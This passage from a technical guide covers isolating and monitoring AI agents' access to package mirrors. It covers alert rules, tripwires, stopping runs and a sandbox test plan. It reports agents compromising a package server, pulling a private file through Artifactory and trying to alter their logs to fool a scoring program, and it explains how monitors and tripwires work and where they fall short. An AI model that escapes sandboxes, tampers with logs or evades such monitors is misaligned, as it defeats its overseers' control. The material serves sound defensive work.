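| Sandboxes | Required a small virtual machine for every job in the research containers | Moving paused jobs to environments that meet the new standard |
| Monitoring | Required monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Installing more sensors on host machines and adding tripwires |
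| Stopping runs | Connected the monitoring to a round-the-clock paging system | Building a tool to stop evaluations across the company, and automatic termination if nobody answers a page |

The technical report describes two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It lists them under "Changes made", but some other items under that heading are still in progress. OpenAI said on 18 August that it now required stronger sandboxes, and on 26 August that it was implementing them, so some jobs may not have met the requirement yet.

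High-risk jobs may no longer have any route to the internet, even through another service. Some can use a cached internet service, and other research jobs may fetch live material through it with case-by-case approval. This resembles using a synchronised mirror for the most dangerous work, although OpenAI doesn't say how these jobs now get their packages.

OpenAI is the only source for these accounts. Its DNS filtering failed on 20 September, less than a month after the technical report, so its controls still had gaps.

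### What to watch for

GitLab describes traffic on a mirror that serves automated builds as monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests. It suggests alerts for long-lived connections, large outbound transfers, any series of requests for missing packages, and any call to an administrative function.

A long connection may mean that an agent is using the mirror as a relay to another computer, but it may also be a large download on a slow network. The amount of data sent in each direction helps to distinguish the two, because a package download should send almost nothing outwards. Download size alone is a poor guide, since the 731-megabyte private file that an agent downloaded through Artifactory was about as large as some PyTorch packages. The file's source should have triggered an alert, because it was not a package registry.

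The alert threshold for requests for missing packages should be higher for agents than for automated builds, because models sometimes invent names. If an agent tries 50 package names and 4% are invented, which is roughly the rate Churilov measured, two will be missing on average. If the errors are independent, an alert triggered by ten different missing names would go off by chance about once in 40,000 such runs. In practice, errors cluster, and a new filter or an outage could set off many alerts at once, so the operator should adjust the threshold after watching normal runs.

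A single administrative call from a sandbox is enough for an alert, because sandboxes have no reason to make such calls. In June, such a rule could have alerted OpenAI's staff the day before the port sweep did.

InfoQ also recommends monitoring the agent's behaviour, including attempts to access credentials and repeated failures followed by a different approach. The second pattern is common in legitimate work, such as when an agent tries another package after a failed installation, so it is more useful for deciding which transcripts to read than for stopping runs automatically.

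The logs need to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the scoring program, although none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders or monitors used. The operator should send the mirror's log entries to a separate machine as requests arrive, because anyone who controls the mirror can edit logs stored on it.

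OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. For example, an operator could leave a fake administrator password where only an intruder would look and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Tripwires produce few false alarms, but they catch only agents that find them.

### Who can stop a run

An alert achieves little if the person who receives it can't act, or decides not to, as happened at OpenAI in June. The company now says it expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring them to justify continuing is the right choice when a mistaken pause wastes only some computing time.

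OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and a run could continue for up to an hour after detection. GitLab, writing before the technical report, said agents compromised the package server within about half an hour of starting the test. For a clear violation, such as a sandbox creating an administrator account, the system should cut off the run immediately and let a person investigate afterwards.

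The person on call must be able to stop a run without permission from the team that owns it, because that team has a reason to want the results. They also need a tested way to stop it. The quickest may be to block the mirror at the firewall, which leaves the agents running but removes their route out. Revoking one run's credential is less disruptive, but it doesn't help if the agent has found a way into the mirror that doesn't require a credential.

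Restarting a run should require a separate decision. OpenAI's new incident plan is meant to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Whoever approves the restart should confirm that the responders have closed the route the agents used, not just that the server is working again.

### A test plan

GitLab's guide describes checking the sandbox by running a flow that prints the results. Operators of other systems can do the same with a short script. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* advises using a disposable environment without production credentials, and warns that a failed `curl` command alone doesn't prove isolation. The site may be down, so the operator should first confirm that an ordinary connected machine can reach it.

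The tests below use the invented mirror from earlier sections. The first six run in a new sandbox, and the next two run on the mirror under its server program's account.

| Test | Command or action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted package installs | `pip install --no-cache-dir beautifulsoup4==4.12.3` | Installation succeeds, and the mirror's log identifies the run |
| A forbidden host fails | `curl https://example.org` | The proxy refuses with a 403 error and logs the host |
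| A direct connection fails | `curl --noproxy '*' --connect-timeout 5 https://1.1.1.1` | No connection |
| An upload fails | `curl -X PUT -d test https://packages.example.com/pypi/test` | The gateway refuses with a 403 error, and no file appears |
| Creating a directory fails | `curl -X MKCOL https://packages.example.com/pypi/test/` | The gateway refuses with a 403 error, and no directory appears |
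| An administrative call fails | Request one of the mirror's administrative addresses | The gateway returns a 404 error, and an alert reaches the person on call |
| The mirror can reach its registry | `curl https://pypi.org/simple/beautifulsoup4/` | The listing appears, if the mirror is a pull-through cache |
| The mirror can't reach an unrelated site | `curl --connect-timeout 5 https://example.org` | No connection, or a refusal from the mirror's own egress proxy |
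| A missing sandbox stops the job | Start a test job from an image without the sandbox program | The job fails before the agent starts |
| A responder can stop a run | Ask the person on call to stop a harmless test run | The run stops within the agreed time, and others continue |

The direct connection test uses an IP address because a failed name lookup could hide an open route. The operator should repeat the test with an IPv6 address. On a pull-through cache, the installation test also needs a package that isn't in the cache, since a cached one will install even if the cache has lost its connection to PyPI.

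In GitLab, the test for a missing sandbox should produce an error saying that the job won't run because the sandbox is required. If the flow starts instead, the 19.6 setting isn't working. A project can also check strict mode by adding a harmless domain to its allowlist. The domain should stay blocked, because strict mode ignores a project's additions.

The operator should run the tests again after every upgrade or change to the network. OpenAI warns that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It is building tools that use its own models to probe its environments regularly. These tools may find flaws that a fixed list of tests misses, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July without finding the flaws its agents used.

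### What the protections cost

Every permitted route needs maintenance, and a mistake can stop legitimate work. GitLab's incident record *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a change to the default configuration that prevented flows from starting when the sandbox was on. The new configuration needed a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, and the sandbox's egress proxy didn't support it. Customised setups kept working. An operator under pressure might turn off the sandbox after such a failure, so the team needs a safe way to restore the previous configuration.

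The burden on OpenAI was much larger. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and on 18 August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting for environments that met the new standard. It estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use for inference. This monitoring covers far more than the mirror, and ordinary log alerts need much less computing.

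Each gateway, proxy and monitor adds software that the operator has to trust and update. Marc Brooker of AWS warned that a bug in the proxy could let an agent bypass the policy. He says AWS tries to reduce this risk by testing the code heavily and writing it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A small team may not be able to do the same for its own proxy.

For such a team, a synchronised mirror on a plain web server may take less work to protect than a pull-through cache. It has no tokens to renew or administrative functions to block, and if its packages are all public, sandboxes don't need a password. But the team has to choose and update the packages, and agents have to wait when they need one the mirror doesn't have.
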